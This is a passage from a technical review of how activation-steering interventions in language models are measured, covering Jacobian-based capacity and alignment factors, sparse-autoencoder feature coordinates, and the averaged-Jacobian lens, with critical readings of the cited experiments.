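J_λᵀ H J_λ = J_λᵀ W_Uᵀ F W_U J_λ = JᵀFJ = G

Their version makes it easier to see that the geometry of the unembedding matters, since two tokens with nearly identical unembedding rows always have nearly identical logit changes. It is also more compact, because H has one row and one column for each entry in the residual stream, while F has one of each for every token in the vocabulary.

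They also show that G at one layer follows from G at the next. With A = I + B_(ℓ+1),

G_ℓ = Aᵀ G_(ℓ+1) A

so distortions can accumulate as one goes back through the layers. The same matrix is familiar from optimization, where it is called the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix. It contains the slopes of the later layers but not their curvature, which is one reason why the predicted divergence can fail for large steps.

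G has only 4,096 rows and columns in an 8-billion-parameter model, but building it would still take thousands of Jacobian products. In practice, one computes Gv instead, with a forward pass to get Jv, a multiplication by F, and a backward pass to apply Jᵀ.

### How many directions matter

If the later layers responded equally to movement in every direction, G would be a multiple of the identity and the length of a steering vector would be all one needed to know. Shafran and Geva tested how far real models are from this in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at layers about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% of the way through. They summarized the eigenvalues λ_i of G by the participation ratio:

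(Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k, so the ratio serves as an effective number of directions. The medians were 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or around 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. The ratio was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late layers.

Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 entries, and found participation ratios of roughly 6 to 34. These are surprisingly close to the figures for the models with around five times as many entries. The output distribution probably explains part of this. If a model splits all its probability between two tokens, the variance depends only on the difference between their logits, and G has a single nonzero eigenvalue whatever the later layers do. Next-token distributions usually favour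 a few plausible tokens, so the low number of directions partly reflects the current prediction. Different directions will matter for a prompt with different plausible tokens.

The two papers agree less on larger models. Wang and colleagues report median effective ranks of only 3 to 6 for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They define effective rank using the entropy of the eigenvalues, which never gives a smaller number than the participation ratio for the same eigenvalues, so the definition can't explain the lower ranks. They kept only the 50 leading directions and about 1,000 tokens, which would miss a long tail of small eigenvalues, and they used prompts where the next word was a verb in a particular form. Any of these choices could have lowered the estimate. Both papers still find that a very small share of the dimensions accounts for most of the sensitivity.

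Golden also found that the detached Jacobian is close to low-rank in models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", its leading output directions corresponded to plausible continuations such as "most". This is only indirect support, because the detached Jacobian omits the responses that distinguish J from a frozen linear map and doesn't weight tokens by probability.

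An effective number of directions is a soft cutoff. A direction outside the sensitive group usually still has a small capacity, and a larger α can make up for it. A vector with a tenth of another's capacity needs ten times the strength for the same predicted divergence, but the prediction may no longer hold at that strength.

### Does capacity predict the size of the change?

Shafran and Geva checked the formula by adding random unit vectors to activations on neutral text and comparing the predicted KL divergence with the observed one. They used 64 vectors and 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128. The predictions closely tracked the observed values at every layer tested. The predictions also held for tokens up to 16 positions after the intervention, where the error was usually smaller, with Qwen as a slight exception.

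The range of strengths makes the result look a bit stronger than it is. Because the prediction is proportional to α², it grows by a factor of about 180,000 from the weakest intervention to the strongest. Predictions could follow this overall growth and still be off by a factor of two at any given strength. Random vectors are also a relatively easy test, because most of their length lies in directions that barely affect the output. A vector with a higher capacity changes the logits more at the same α, so its effect stops being small at a lower α.

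Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the error of the KL formula is guaranteed to stay below a chosen fraction of the prediction. This radius is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of G that they keep, which can be tiny. In one configuration of their numerical study, the steps were 1,183 times as long as the radius. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, the formula can still be accurate for much longer steps, but this has to be tested by experiment.

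Shafran and Geva compared the capacity of unit vectors that represent concepts, either difference-in-means directions or linear-probe weights, with that of random unit vectors. They summed capacity over the current token and several later ones. The difference-in-means directions had 90.4% more capacity than random directions and 26.4% more than probes, while probes had 37.6% more than random directions. (These percentages compare medians, so they don't multiply out exactly.) The predicted KL divergence depends on the square of capacity, so 90.4% more capacity means about 3.6 times the divergence at the same strength.

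That advantage is clear but much smaller than it could be. As a rough model, suppose Llama's sensitivity were spread evenly over 47 of its 4,096 dimensions. A vector entirely within those 47 would have √(4096/47) ≈ 9 times the capacity of a random one. By that comparison, most of a typical concept vector's length lies in directions that have little effect on the output. The paper's "causal probes" are confined to high-capacity directions in an attempt to avoid this.

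### From any change to the intended change

To predict whether an intervention promotes a concept, one first has to say which outputs express it. Shafran and Geva represent a concept by a set C of tokens. Let r be a vector with a 1 for each token in C and a 0 for all others. The concept's probability mass is then P = rᵀp, and its first-order change is

ΔP ≈ α rᵀFJv = α Cov_p(r, Jv)

A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

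ΔP ≈ α · σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv)

They call the last three terms capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

Responsiveness has a simple form. If one draws a token from p, the corresponding entry of r is 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise. Since r² = r, its variance is E[r²] − E[r]² = P − P², and

σ_p(r) = √(P(1 − P))

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the concept's probability P is 0.5. It falls to 0.1 when P is 0.01 and to 0.01 when P is 0.0001. It also falls when the concept is nearly certain, since little probability is left to gain.

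Alignment shows whether the concept's logits rise relative to the others. Let m_C be the average of Jv over the concept tokens and m_rest its average over all other tokens, both weighted by probability. Writing out the covariance gives

ΔP ≈ α P(1 − P)(m_C − m_rest)

so the sign of the alignment is the sign of m_C − m_rest. A vector can raise every French token's logit and still make French less likely, provided it raises the other likely tokens' logits by more.

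Suppose the concept is French, and the model gives "le" a probability of 0.2, "the" 0.5 and an exclamation mark 0.3. One vector raises the logit of "le" at a rate of 1 and doesn't change the other logits. Another raises the logit of the exclamation mark at a rate of 2.

| | Vector that raises "le" | Vector that raises "!" |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Responsiveness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
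| Alignment | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Rate of change of P | +0.16 | −0.12 |

The second vector has more than twice the capacity of the first, and the formula correctly predicts that it makes French less likely.

A concept's responsiveness depends on whether it is measured in probability or log-odds. Dividing the last formula for ΔP by P(1 − P) gives the change in the concept's log-odds, which is α(m_C − m_rest). On that scale a concept with a tiny probability can respond as strongly as any other, for the same reason that Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits when comparing components. Someone steering a model usually cares about probability, though, because a concept that goes from one in a million to ten in a million is still very unlikely to appear in the text.

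### One vector at different positions

Shafran and Geva illustrate the factors with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". For each token position, they compute the first-order effect of adding a difference-in-means vector for green on the probability that the next word is "green". Responsiveness is the same at every position because the output distribution at the end of the prompt is the same. The final position has the highest capacity, but the vector's alignment there is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". They report that intervening at the earlier word has 3.2 times the effect of intervening at the final position.

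The reported numbers are not quite consistent. The final position is said to have more than three times the capacity of earlier positions. If those include the word "green", the alignment ratio of 0.88/0.14 ≈ 6.3 should be divided by more than 3, which leaves an advantage of at most 2.1. The reported advantage of 3.2 would require the final position to have only about twice the capacity of "green". Perhaps "more than three times" describes most of the earlier positions but not "green". The example still shows that the position where the output is most sensitive needn't be the best place to steer.

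### What counts as a concept in the experiments

The broader experiments use 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, sampled from an existing list of concepts found in language models. For each concept, Shafran and Geva had GPT-4.1 mini complete 304 sentence openings so that they expressed the concept. They also had it complete the same openings neutrally. A token belongs to the concept if it occurs in the concept's training sentences and never in the neutral ones.

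This rule is easy to automate but very noisy. One occurrence among 243 sentences is enough, so an ordinary word that happens to be missing from the neutral sentences counts as part of the concept. The rule also leaves out relevant words that GPT-4.1 mini didn't use. And some concepts don't correspond well to any set of words, since a text can be sarcastic or poorly argued without containing any token that shows it. Except where a judge reads the generated text, the results below therefore measure how interventions affect lists of words that tend to accompany a concept.

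### Can an intervention promote an unlikely word?

If responsiveness limits what an intervention can achieve, most of the probability it moves should go to tokens that were already fairly likely. Shafran and Geva added vectors at 11 strengths and measured what share of all probability increases went to the 2.5% of tokens that were originally most likely. To separate usable interventions from ones that broke the model, they had a language model rate the fluency of the generated text.

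When normalized fluency was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the top 2.5% of tokens received about 94.5% of the increase. Random vectors produced the same pattern as difference-in-means vectors, which suggests that the context restricts which tokens gain probability. In Llama and Mistral, strengths of 10 and above moved substantial probability to other tokens, but fluency had already dropped below 0.6. In Gemma and Qwen, the increase stayed mostly within the original group even at high strengths.

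The 94.5% figure implies only a loose restriction. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the top 2.5% is 2,500 tokens, many of which the model would almost never choose. These tokens also already hold nearly all the probability, and a small logit change alters each token's probability in proportion to its current value, so even random logit shifts would put most of the increase there. The experiment does show that interventions rarely make the model produce words from far outside the plausible range while the text stays fluent. It doesn't show how easily they can promote a word that ranks, say, 1,000th.

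### Does one best direction work everywhere?

At a given activation, one can compute the direction that promotes the concept most efficiently. Shafran and Geva use

v* ∝ (G + ηI)⁻¹ JᵀFr

with a small constant η = 0.0001 that keeps the inverse stable. The vector JᵀFr is the gradient of P with respect to h, and multiplying by the inverse of G favours directions that raise P without moving the rest of the output much. Wang and colleagues design steering vectors with nearly the same formula. Apart from the effect of η, v* is the direction with the highest possible alignment.

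Shafran and Geva computed v* separately for up to 16 token positions in each of eight neutral texts per concept. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly at right angles. They became more similar in later layers, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2.

A low cosine alone would be weak evidence, because so many directions barely affect the output that two vectors can point in quite different directions and still have the same effect. So they also measured how well the best direction from one context aligned in another, as a fraction of the alignment achieved by the other context's own best direction. The average fraction was below 0.1 in early layers and never exceeded 0.4 in later ones.

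This is good evidence that a direction tuned to one context does not transfer, but v* is tuned very closely to its context. It can rely on whichever concept token is plausible at that point, and the inverse of G gives extra weight to low-capacity directions, which may be useful only there. A vector that averages over many texts, like a difference in means, could promote the concept moderately well in most contexts without being the best choice in any of them. The transfer test doesn't compare v* with such a vector.

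### All three factors together

For the main test, Shafran and Geva used 16,000 passages of 256 tokens from the C4 web-text dataset. They added difference-in-means vectors at the last position or one of the seven before it and measured the actual change in the concept's probability mass at the last position. Within each model, layer and concept, they labelled the top quarter of cases on each factor high and the bottom quarter low, which gave eight combinations of labels.

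Concept promotion was strongest when capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high. It was 84% lower when only capacity was low and 95% lower when only responsiveness was low. When only alignment was low, the vector suppressed its own concept. When all three were low, the vector had almost no effect. Cases with exactly one low factor made up 26% to 31% of the labelled cases, depending on the model.

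The first-order effect is the product of the three factors, so small enough interventions had to produce some version of this result. The experiment shows that the pattern also holds for real interventions on ordinary text. The percentages don't rank the factors, because halving any one of them halves the predicted effect. Low responsiveness was the more damaging condition here largely because P varies so widely. A concept word may have a probability of 0.3 in one sentence and 0.00001 in the next.

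The reversal is more informative about difference-in-means vectors. Alignment near zero would only make a vector ineffective, so for suppression to occur, the cases in the bottom quarter must have had negative alignment often enough, or strongly enough, to outweigh the rest. A vector that expresses a concept on average can therefore suppress it in many individual sentences.

### Choosing where to steer

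The most useful evidence comes from a test with generated text, because there the outcome no longer depends on the token lists. At each step of generation, Shafran and Geva computed the predicted effect of adding the concept vector at each earlier position i:

R_i = rᵀF J_i v

where J_i is the Jacobian from the activation at position i to the next-token logits. One backward pass is enough for this, since it gives the gradient of P at every position at once. They then steered only a quarter of the positions, choosing those with the highest R, those with the lowest R, or a random selection, and repeated the choice for the next token.

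A language model rated how clearly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings. The averages over layers and concepts were:

| Model | Highest R | Random positions | Lowest R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

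Steering at the positions with the highest R scored higher than steering at random positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44.2% on average. Steering at the positions with the lowest R reduced the score by 15.5% on average. All three conditions used the same vector and number of positions, so the local derivative evidently helps predict where a full-size intervention will work. The scores were still low in absolute terms and varied a lot between concepts, with standard deviations of around 0.15, so even the best positions for a given vector may work poorly.

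## How is an intervention's effect measured in feature coordinates?

Feature coordinates describe the change an intervention makes inside the model, using a dictionary of directions that often have a recognizable meaning, such as weddings or the last digit of a year. The drawback is that the coordinates depend on the dictionary and on the method used to compute them.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

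A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes a coefficient for every feature, and a decoder, which adds up the feature directions weighted by those coefficients. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give a general form. With h for the activation, a_i for the coefficient of feature i and d_i for its decoder direction, it is

u = W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc,  a = σ(u)

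ĥ = b_dec + Σ_i a_i d_i

where b_enc and b_dec are learned constants and ĥ is the reconstruction. The error e = h − ĥ is whatever the dictionary misses, so for every activation

h = b_dec + Σ_i a_i d_i + e

There are many more features than entries in h. Training makes e short while keeping most coefficients at zero. In a TopK SAE, the function σ keeps the k largest entries of u and sets the rest to zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, σ keeps each u_i that exceeds a learned threshold θ_i and sets the rest to zero. L0 is the average number of nonzero coefficients.

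An intervention can change both the coefficients and the error. The constant b_dec cancels, which leaves

αv = Σ_i Δa_i d_i + Δe

This equation always holds, but a large Δe means that the coordinates describe only a small part of the intervention.

### Three ways to read a coordinate

Suppose a dictionary has two directions of length 1, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an intervention adds exactly d₁. The simplest measurement is the inner product of the change with each direction, which gives 1 for d₁ and 0.6 for d₂. The second value is 0.6 only because the two directions overlap, even though the intervention added none of d₂.

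Least squares instead looks for the coefficients c whose weighted sum of directions comes closest to the change. If the columns of D are the feature directions,

c = D⁺(αv),  where D⁺ = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ if the directions are linearly independent

D⁺ is the pseudoinverse of D. In the example, c is (1, 0), which is what the intervention added. When the directions reproduce the change exactly, as they do here, the inner products equal DᵀDc, so each one mixes a feature's own coefficient with those of all the features that overlap with it.

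Least squares loses this advantage when there are more directions than dimensions, as in any SAE. For example, if we add a third direction, d₃ = (0.6, −0.8), the same change equals both 1 × d₁ and 0.83 × d₂ + 0.83 × d₃. The pseudoinverse gives the exact solution with the smallest sum of squares, about (0.58, 0.35, 0.35), which spreads a change along one feature over all three. Recovering (1, 0, 0) requires an additional preference for using few features.

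The trained encoder has learned such a preference. It computes u_i with its own direction k_i, a row of W_enc, which can differ from d_i and so can compensate for overlap. To measure an intervention, one encodes the activation with and without it and subtracts. The thresholds make this reading nonlinear, though. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.5 and the intervention always raises u_i by 1:

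| u_i before | u_i after | Change in the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | +2 |
| 3.0 | 4.0 | +1 |

The same intervention can change a feature's measured activation by 0, 1 or 2, depending on the prompt. In a TopK SAE, a feature can drop to zero because the intervention strengthened another feature.

### Why the encoder misreads a steering vector

Running the encoder on the steering vector itself, without the subtraction, gives misleading results, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They computed a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and encoded it with an SAE for the same layer. The two strongest features had coefficients of 95.04 and 36.34. When they encoded a vector of zeros, the same two features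 had coefficients of 89.06 and 35.94, so nearly all of the steering vector's apparent content came from the encoder's constants.

Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so the encoder's constants dominate. Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem, because the constants are there to offset components that activations have whatever the text is about. Subtracting one activation from another removes these components, so the constants have nothing to offset.

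Mayne and colleagues also found that 51.2% of the features active on either set of prompts were more active on the prompts without corrigibility. A faithful description of the vector would give these features negative coefficients, which an SAE can't produce. A negative component along one feature's direction can also show up as a positive coefficient on another feature. For example, the steering vector pointed away from feature 14004, which was active mainly on the prompts without corrigibility. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either set, but its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 14004, so the encoder gave feature 3517 a positive coefficient.

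Encoding the individual activations first and subtracting afterwards avoids both problems. Let Δā_i be the difference in feature i's average coefficient between the two sets of texts, and ē₊ and ē₋ the average errors. Then the difference-in-means vector is

v = Σ_i Δā_i d_i + (ē₊ − ē₋)

so negative coefficients are possible, the constants cancel, and only the difference in average error is missing from the feature description. Mayne and colleagues proposed this and left it for future work. Others have since built steering vectors this way, including *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026), which encodes sentences in the target language and in other languages, keeps the features that differ most, and retains the sign of each difference.

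The order of operations doesn't help if α is very large, because h + αv is then unlike any activation in the SAE's training data.

### What went in and what the model did with it

If someone adds 3d_i, a reading of about 3 on feature i at the same layer confirms only that the code works. Measuring how the addition affects the model's later computation requires encoding a later layer with that layer's own SAE, again with and without the intervention.

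Even a change at a later layer needn't involve any computation, because the residual stream carries αv forward by itself. If c is the sum of the changes in the outputs of the blocks in between, then for feature j of the later SAE

Δu_j = k_jᵀ(αv) + k_jᵀc

The first term can be large even if later blocks don't respond to the intervention, because it is enough for the later dictionary to contain a direction similar to v. Only the second term shows that later blocks responded.

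Such duplicates are common. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found in *ReSAE* that a linear map with a constant term predicts much of a later layer's activation from an earlier one in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B. Separately trained SAEs therefore use part of their capacity on the same information. *ReSAE* instead trains the later SAE only on what the map can't predict. The directions within the resulting dictionaries were less redundant. In Pythia, the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.222 to 0.189 at k = 80. A change in one of these features is more likely to be new at that layer. But the map comes from correlations in ordinary text, so it may predict the response to an artificial addition badly, especially where the next layer partly cancels what the previous one wrote, an effect Patrawala and colleagues observed.

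### Feature effects in generated text

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured effects beyond a single run of the model. For each steering vector, they had Gemma-2-2B write 896 texts of 32 tokens with the vector added at layer 12. They then ran the finished texts back through the model up to layer 12 and averaged the coefficients of the SAE's 16,384 features over all texts and positions. Subtracting the same averages for texts that the model wrote without steering gives the feature-effect vector:

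y = E_steered[a] − E_unsteered[a]

The second run starts from the text alone, so y describes what the model wrote and doesn't include the added vector. It also reflects how each changed word affects later words, which the Jacobian misses.

A feature's effect can be quite different from what activates it. One feature responds to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction made the model write years, so the features it affected most included those for the number two, the last digit of a year and the third digit of a year like 2015. The month feature wasn't among the ten most affected. Similarly, steering with a feature that responds to "say" increased one that responds to "hello". In both cases, the decoder direction promotes what tends to come after the text that activates the feature.

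Chalnev and colleagues used these measurements to choose steering vectors. They fitted a linear function, ŷ = xM + b, that predicts the feature effects of a vector x. The training data were 50,000 directions from a larger SAE at the same layer, each with its measured effects. To steer towards feature j, they took

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

and rescaled it to length 1. M_j, the jth column of M, points in the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature j. The second term steers away from the effects in b, which the function predicts for every vector regardless of its direction.

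This formula seems to ignore side effects on the other 16,383 features, but it worked far better than using the pseudoinverse of M to find a vector that changes only feature j. A language model rated the generated texts for topic coverage and coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1. Over nine topics, the best score at any strength averaged 0.360 for the formula and 0.120 for the pseudoinverse. Chalnev and colleagues attribute this gap partly to how they set the strengths. They had strengthened each training vector until the model's loss rose by 0.5, then recorded its effects as if it had length 1. Directions that disrupt the model needed less strength, so their recorded effects in M are smaller, which already penalizes them. Dividing by capacity would have a similar effect.

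With the same scoring, difference-in-means vectors averaged 0.217 and plain decoder directions averaged 0.129. The advantage over both was smaller in Gemma-2-9B, where the average was 0.338, against 0.253 for difference-in-means vectors and 0.218 for decoder directions. Difference-in-means vectors scored highest on four of the nine topics in that model.

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the linear function but replaced the single target feature with many. The researchers encoded texts with and without the desired behaviour and subtracted the average coefficients. They discarded features active on more than 1% of tokens or strongest on the marker that opens every text, then kept the largest differences as the target. In their tests, the average rose from 0.365 to 0.470 in the 2-billion-parameter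 model and from 0.347 to 0.398 in the larger one, where the method was best on only four topics. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because they tuned how many features to keep and the single-feature method had no such tuning.

Researchers can also use feature coordinates to edit an existing vector. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) starts from a difference in means, subtracts features whose descriptions suggest they are noise, and adds others whose descriptions fit the goal.

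### Scale, size and reproducibility of the dictionary

The units of a feature coordinate are partly arbitrary. Doubling a decoder direction and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but it halves the reported change in the coefficient and doubles the inner product with the direction. Scaling all decoder directions to length 1 removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't make features comparable, because some have much larger typical coefficients or are active far more often than others.

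In the month example, the largest effect was 4.58, on feature 6810, which is active on 45% of tokens. The next largest was 1.38. Chalnev and colleagues describe feature 6810 as having "no clear pattern" in one table and as "mostly copyright licenses" in another. Discarding such features, as Soo and colleagues do, makes the list easier to read but could hide a broad change in the text.

A larger dictionary can split one feature into several. Suppose a small SAE has one feature for London, while a larger SAE has separate features for London as a place to live and London as a seat of government. The same intervention may raise the small SAE's London feature by 3 but raise only one of the two features in the larger SAE. Someone who measured only the other feature would see no effect. A dictionary can also lack the feature. Chalnev and colleagues found a London feature for the smaller Gemma model,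 but the SAE they used for the 9-billion-parameter model had none that responded only to London. They instead used a mix of features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

Retraining an SAE of the same size with a different random seed can change the directions too. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares two dictionaries by matching each direction to its closest counterpart in the other dictionary and averaging the cosine similarities. In a small transformer for a modulo-113 task, the reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that reconstruction can stop improving while the directions are hardly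 more similar than chance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another training run would yield the same coordinates, and repeating the measurement with a second SAE is a better check.

### The error affects the output

Replacing h with its reconstruction adds −e to the activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) measured how this changes the predictions of GPT-2 small on about two million tokens. It confirmed an earlier finding that adding −e causes a much larger KL divergence than adding a random vector of the same length. This had seemed a serious defect of SAEs, because it suggested that they discard exactly the information the model's predictions depend on.

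But a random vector sets too low a baseline, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and most directions barely affect the output, as the low effective rank of G shows. Lee and Heimersheim therefore drew pairs of random vectors with the same covariance as real activations and used their differences as the baseline. The KL divergence from the SAE error was mostly similar to the baseline's, though the comparison varied by layer. The error seems to affect the output about as much as an ordinary change of its size, which is reassuring about SAEs but means e can't be treated as harmless noise.

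Engels and colleagues studied the error in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function of h predicted about half of the error vector on average, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. Larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. Random noise would show neither pattern, and they suggest that the predictable part contains features the dictionary hasn't learned yet. When they inserted the predictable and unpredictable parts into the model separately, each part worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

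An intervention may consequently work through Δe while the coordinates barely change. Multiplying the earlier equation for αv by the Jacobian shows how much each part contributes to the output, to first order:

J(αv) = Σ_i Δa_i Jd_i + JΔe

If the last term is large, a description in terms of features omits much of what moved the logits.

One way to deal with the error is to train the SAE on the output as well. An end-to-end SAE is trained to keep the model's output distribution the same when its reconstruction replaces h, and one variant is also trained to preserve the activations at later layers. Their reconstructions are often further from h than a standard SAE's, yet they change the output less. Lee and Heimersheim found that end-to-end training did not give feature directions a stronger influence on the output at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, although one would expect it to. At a similar L0,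 features from the pure end-to-end SAE had the weakest effects of the three types tested, perhaps because their directions are spread more evenly through the space. Within each type, SAEs with a lower L0 had more influential features. Lee and Heimersheim caution that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active features.

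Poduval and colleagues (2026) also found that better reconstruction doesn't always preserve a model's predictions better. On Pythia-1.4B, their SAEs explained 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance in activations, compared with 82.3% to 90.2% for ordinary SAEs. But replacing four layers at once with their SAEs damaged predictions less, as long as each SAE received activations from an unmodified run. When each SAE instead received activations already altered by the earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better at very low k, and the new SAEs did better only at k = 160 and 320. So an SAE that is accurate on clean activations may not be accurate after an upstream intervention.

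### From features to tokens

To label a feature by its effect on the output, researchers often multiply its direction d_i by the unembedding matrix W_U. The highest entries of W_U d_i correspond to the tokens that the feature promotes directly. The coefficient a_i only rescales the entries, so the same list of tokens applies to every prompt. For many features, particularly in early layers, the list consists of unrelated word fragments.

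Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, attribute this partly to the missing responses of later blocks. They replace the direct effect with

W_U (I + B_L) ⋯ (I + B_(ℓ+1)) d_i

which is Jd_i apart from the final normalization. Since this depends on the context, they compute it from activations on about 33,000 tokens of text. The resulting lists are fairly stable: for GPT-2 small, the tokens shared by lists from three different text samples made up 89% of all the tokens on them.

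They treat the encoder similarly, to find which input tokens activate a feature. They start from the encoder direction k_i and go backwards through the earlier layers to the embeddings. They then score every possible replacement for the current token by how much it would raise u_i. They use u_i rather than a_i because a_i has zero slope when the feature is below its threshold, so it would give no information about what could activate the feature.

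To test the input lists, Lee and colleagues collected at least 20 sentences that activate each feature and checked how many of the most activating tokens were among the method's top 25. For the output lists, they steered along each feature after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that", at strengths that produced a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. They checked how many of the 25 tokens that rose most in rank were in the method's top 25. The logit-lens columns below use only the direct effect. Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value and measures the change in logits, and its column shows the best of three versions. All scores are percentages.

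| Model | Input: logit lens | Input: Query Lens | Output: logit lens | Output: clamping | Output: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.84 | 39.32 | 12.57 | 13.61 | 15.24 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.71 | 21.82 | 6.13 | 9.74 | 10.63 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.74 | 14.14 | 7.84 | 8.37 | 9.26 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 1.91 | 21.69 | 8.31 | 8.89 | 9.36 |

The improvement is large on the input side but modest on the output side, where the 95% confidence intervals of all three methods overlap for Qwen. A score of 9% to 15% means that only two to four of the 25 tokens were right. The test may be partly responsible for the low scores, because a token can rise thousands of ranks and still be far too unlikely to appear. A larger dictionary also lowered the output score in Gemma-3-4B, from 6.99% with 16,000 features to 3.53% with 65,000.

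A language model also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each list fitted a single theme. The average for output lists rose from 5.06 to 6.96 in Qwen and by less in the other models. A coherent list is easier to label, but coherence doesn't show that the feature promotes those tokens.

Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer responds only to a small subspace of the feature direction, which they call a channel. In GPT-2 small, they fitted rank-64 linear maps from feature directions to the responses of later layers. Maps to the same layer had similar column spaces, whichever layer the features came from, and maps to different layers did not. However, a map's column space contains the responses that the layer writes. The directions the layer responds to are in the row space, which the comparison leaves out. The result is therefore better evidence that a layer's responses share output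 directions than that the layer reads selectively.

Whether it helps to include the later blocks' responses depends on depth. In Gemma-3-1B, doing so raised the output score from 1.0% to 4.6% at layer 7 but lowered it from 18.3% to 15.6% at layer 22. Lee and colleagues explain this by variation between contexts. This variation made up 89% of the average squared length of the vector that reached the final layer at layer 7, compared with 20% at layer 22. Near the output, later blocks contribute little to a feature's typical effect, so including them adds mostly variation. A simpler version, which counts each later block's response to the feature but ignores how blocks respond to one another, varied much less. It matched the full calculation at layers 7 and 13 and beat it at layers 17 and 22, though the direct effect alone was the best predictor at layer 22.

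## What does averaging the Jacobian over many contexts add?

Lee and colleagues averaged the effect of one feature direction at a time. Averaging the Jacobian instead gives a matrix that applies to every direction, and a researcher computes it only once per layer. However, the average may not describe any particular context well.

### The Jacobian lens

The best-known use of an averaged Jacobian comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They start from the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t and take the derivative of the final-layer stream at every position t′ from t onwards. They then average over t, over t′ and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data:

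J̄ = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)],  t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they replace all the later layers with this one matrix and apply the usual normalization and unembedding:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U N(J̄h))

Sorting the vocabulary by this score gives a short list of words, which is the Jacobian lens's readout. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model studied, the calculation stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

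Each token i has its own lens vector, v_i = J̄ᵀw_i, where w_i is the token's row in the unembedding matrix W_U. This vector is a row of the averaged Jacobian W_U J̄. Leaving aside the final normalization, its inner product with an added vector αv estimates how much the addition raises the token's logit in an average context, and its inner product with h gives the token's score in the readout. Because v_i has as many entries as h, a researcher can also add it to the residual stream or treat it as an entry in a feature dictionary whose features are already labeled with tokens.

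These interpretations involve two approximations. The derivative of the final normalization differs between contexts, and the lens applies the normalization after averaging, so W_U J̄ isn't exactly the average of J. The readout also multiplies J̄ by the whole activation, although a slope predicts changes in the output rather than the output itself. J̄h would be the average effect of adding h to other activations if the model responded linearly to an addition that large.

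### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Replacing J̄ with the identity gives the logit lens, which leaves out how later layers transform the activation. The tuned lens uses a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's output distribution. Its readout can therefore reflect anything in the activation that correlates with the eventual output, whereas J̄ is built from the effects of small changes to the activation.

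The difference is easiest to see when the model needs an intermediate step. In one example, the prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the sun. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only word fragments below layer 58 (Gurnee and colleagues number layers as percentages of the model's depth). The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards and so skips the intermediate step.

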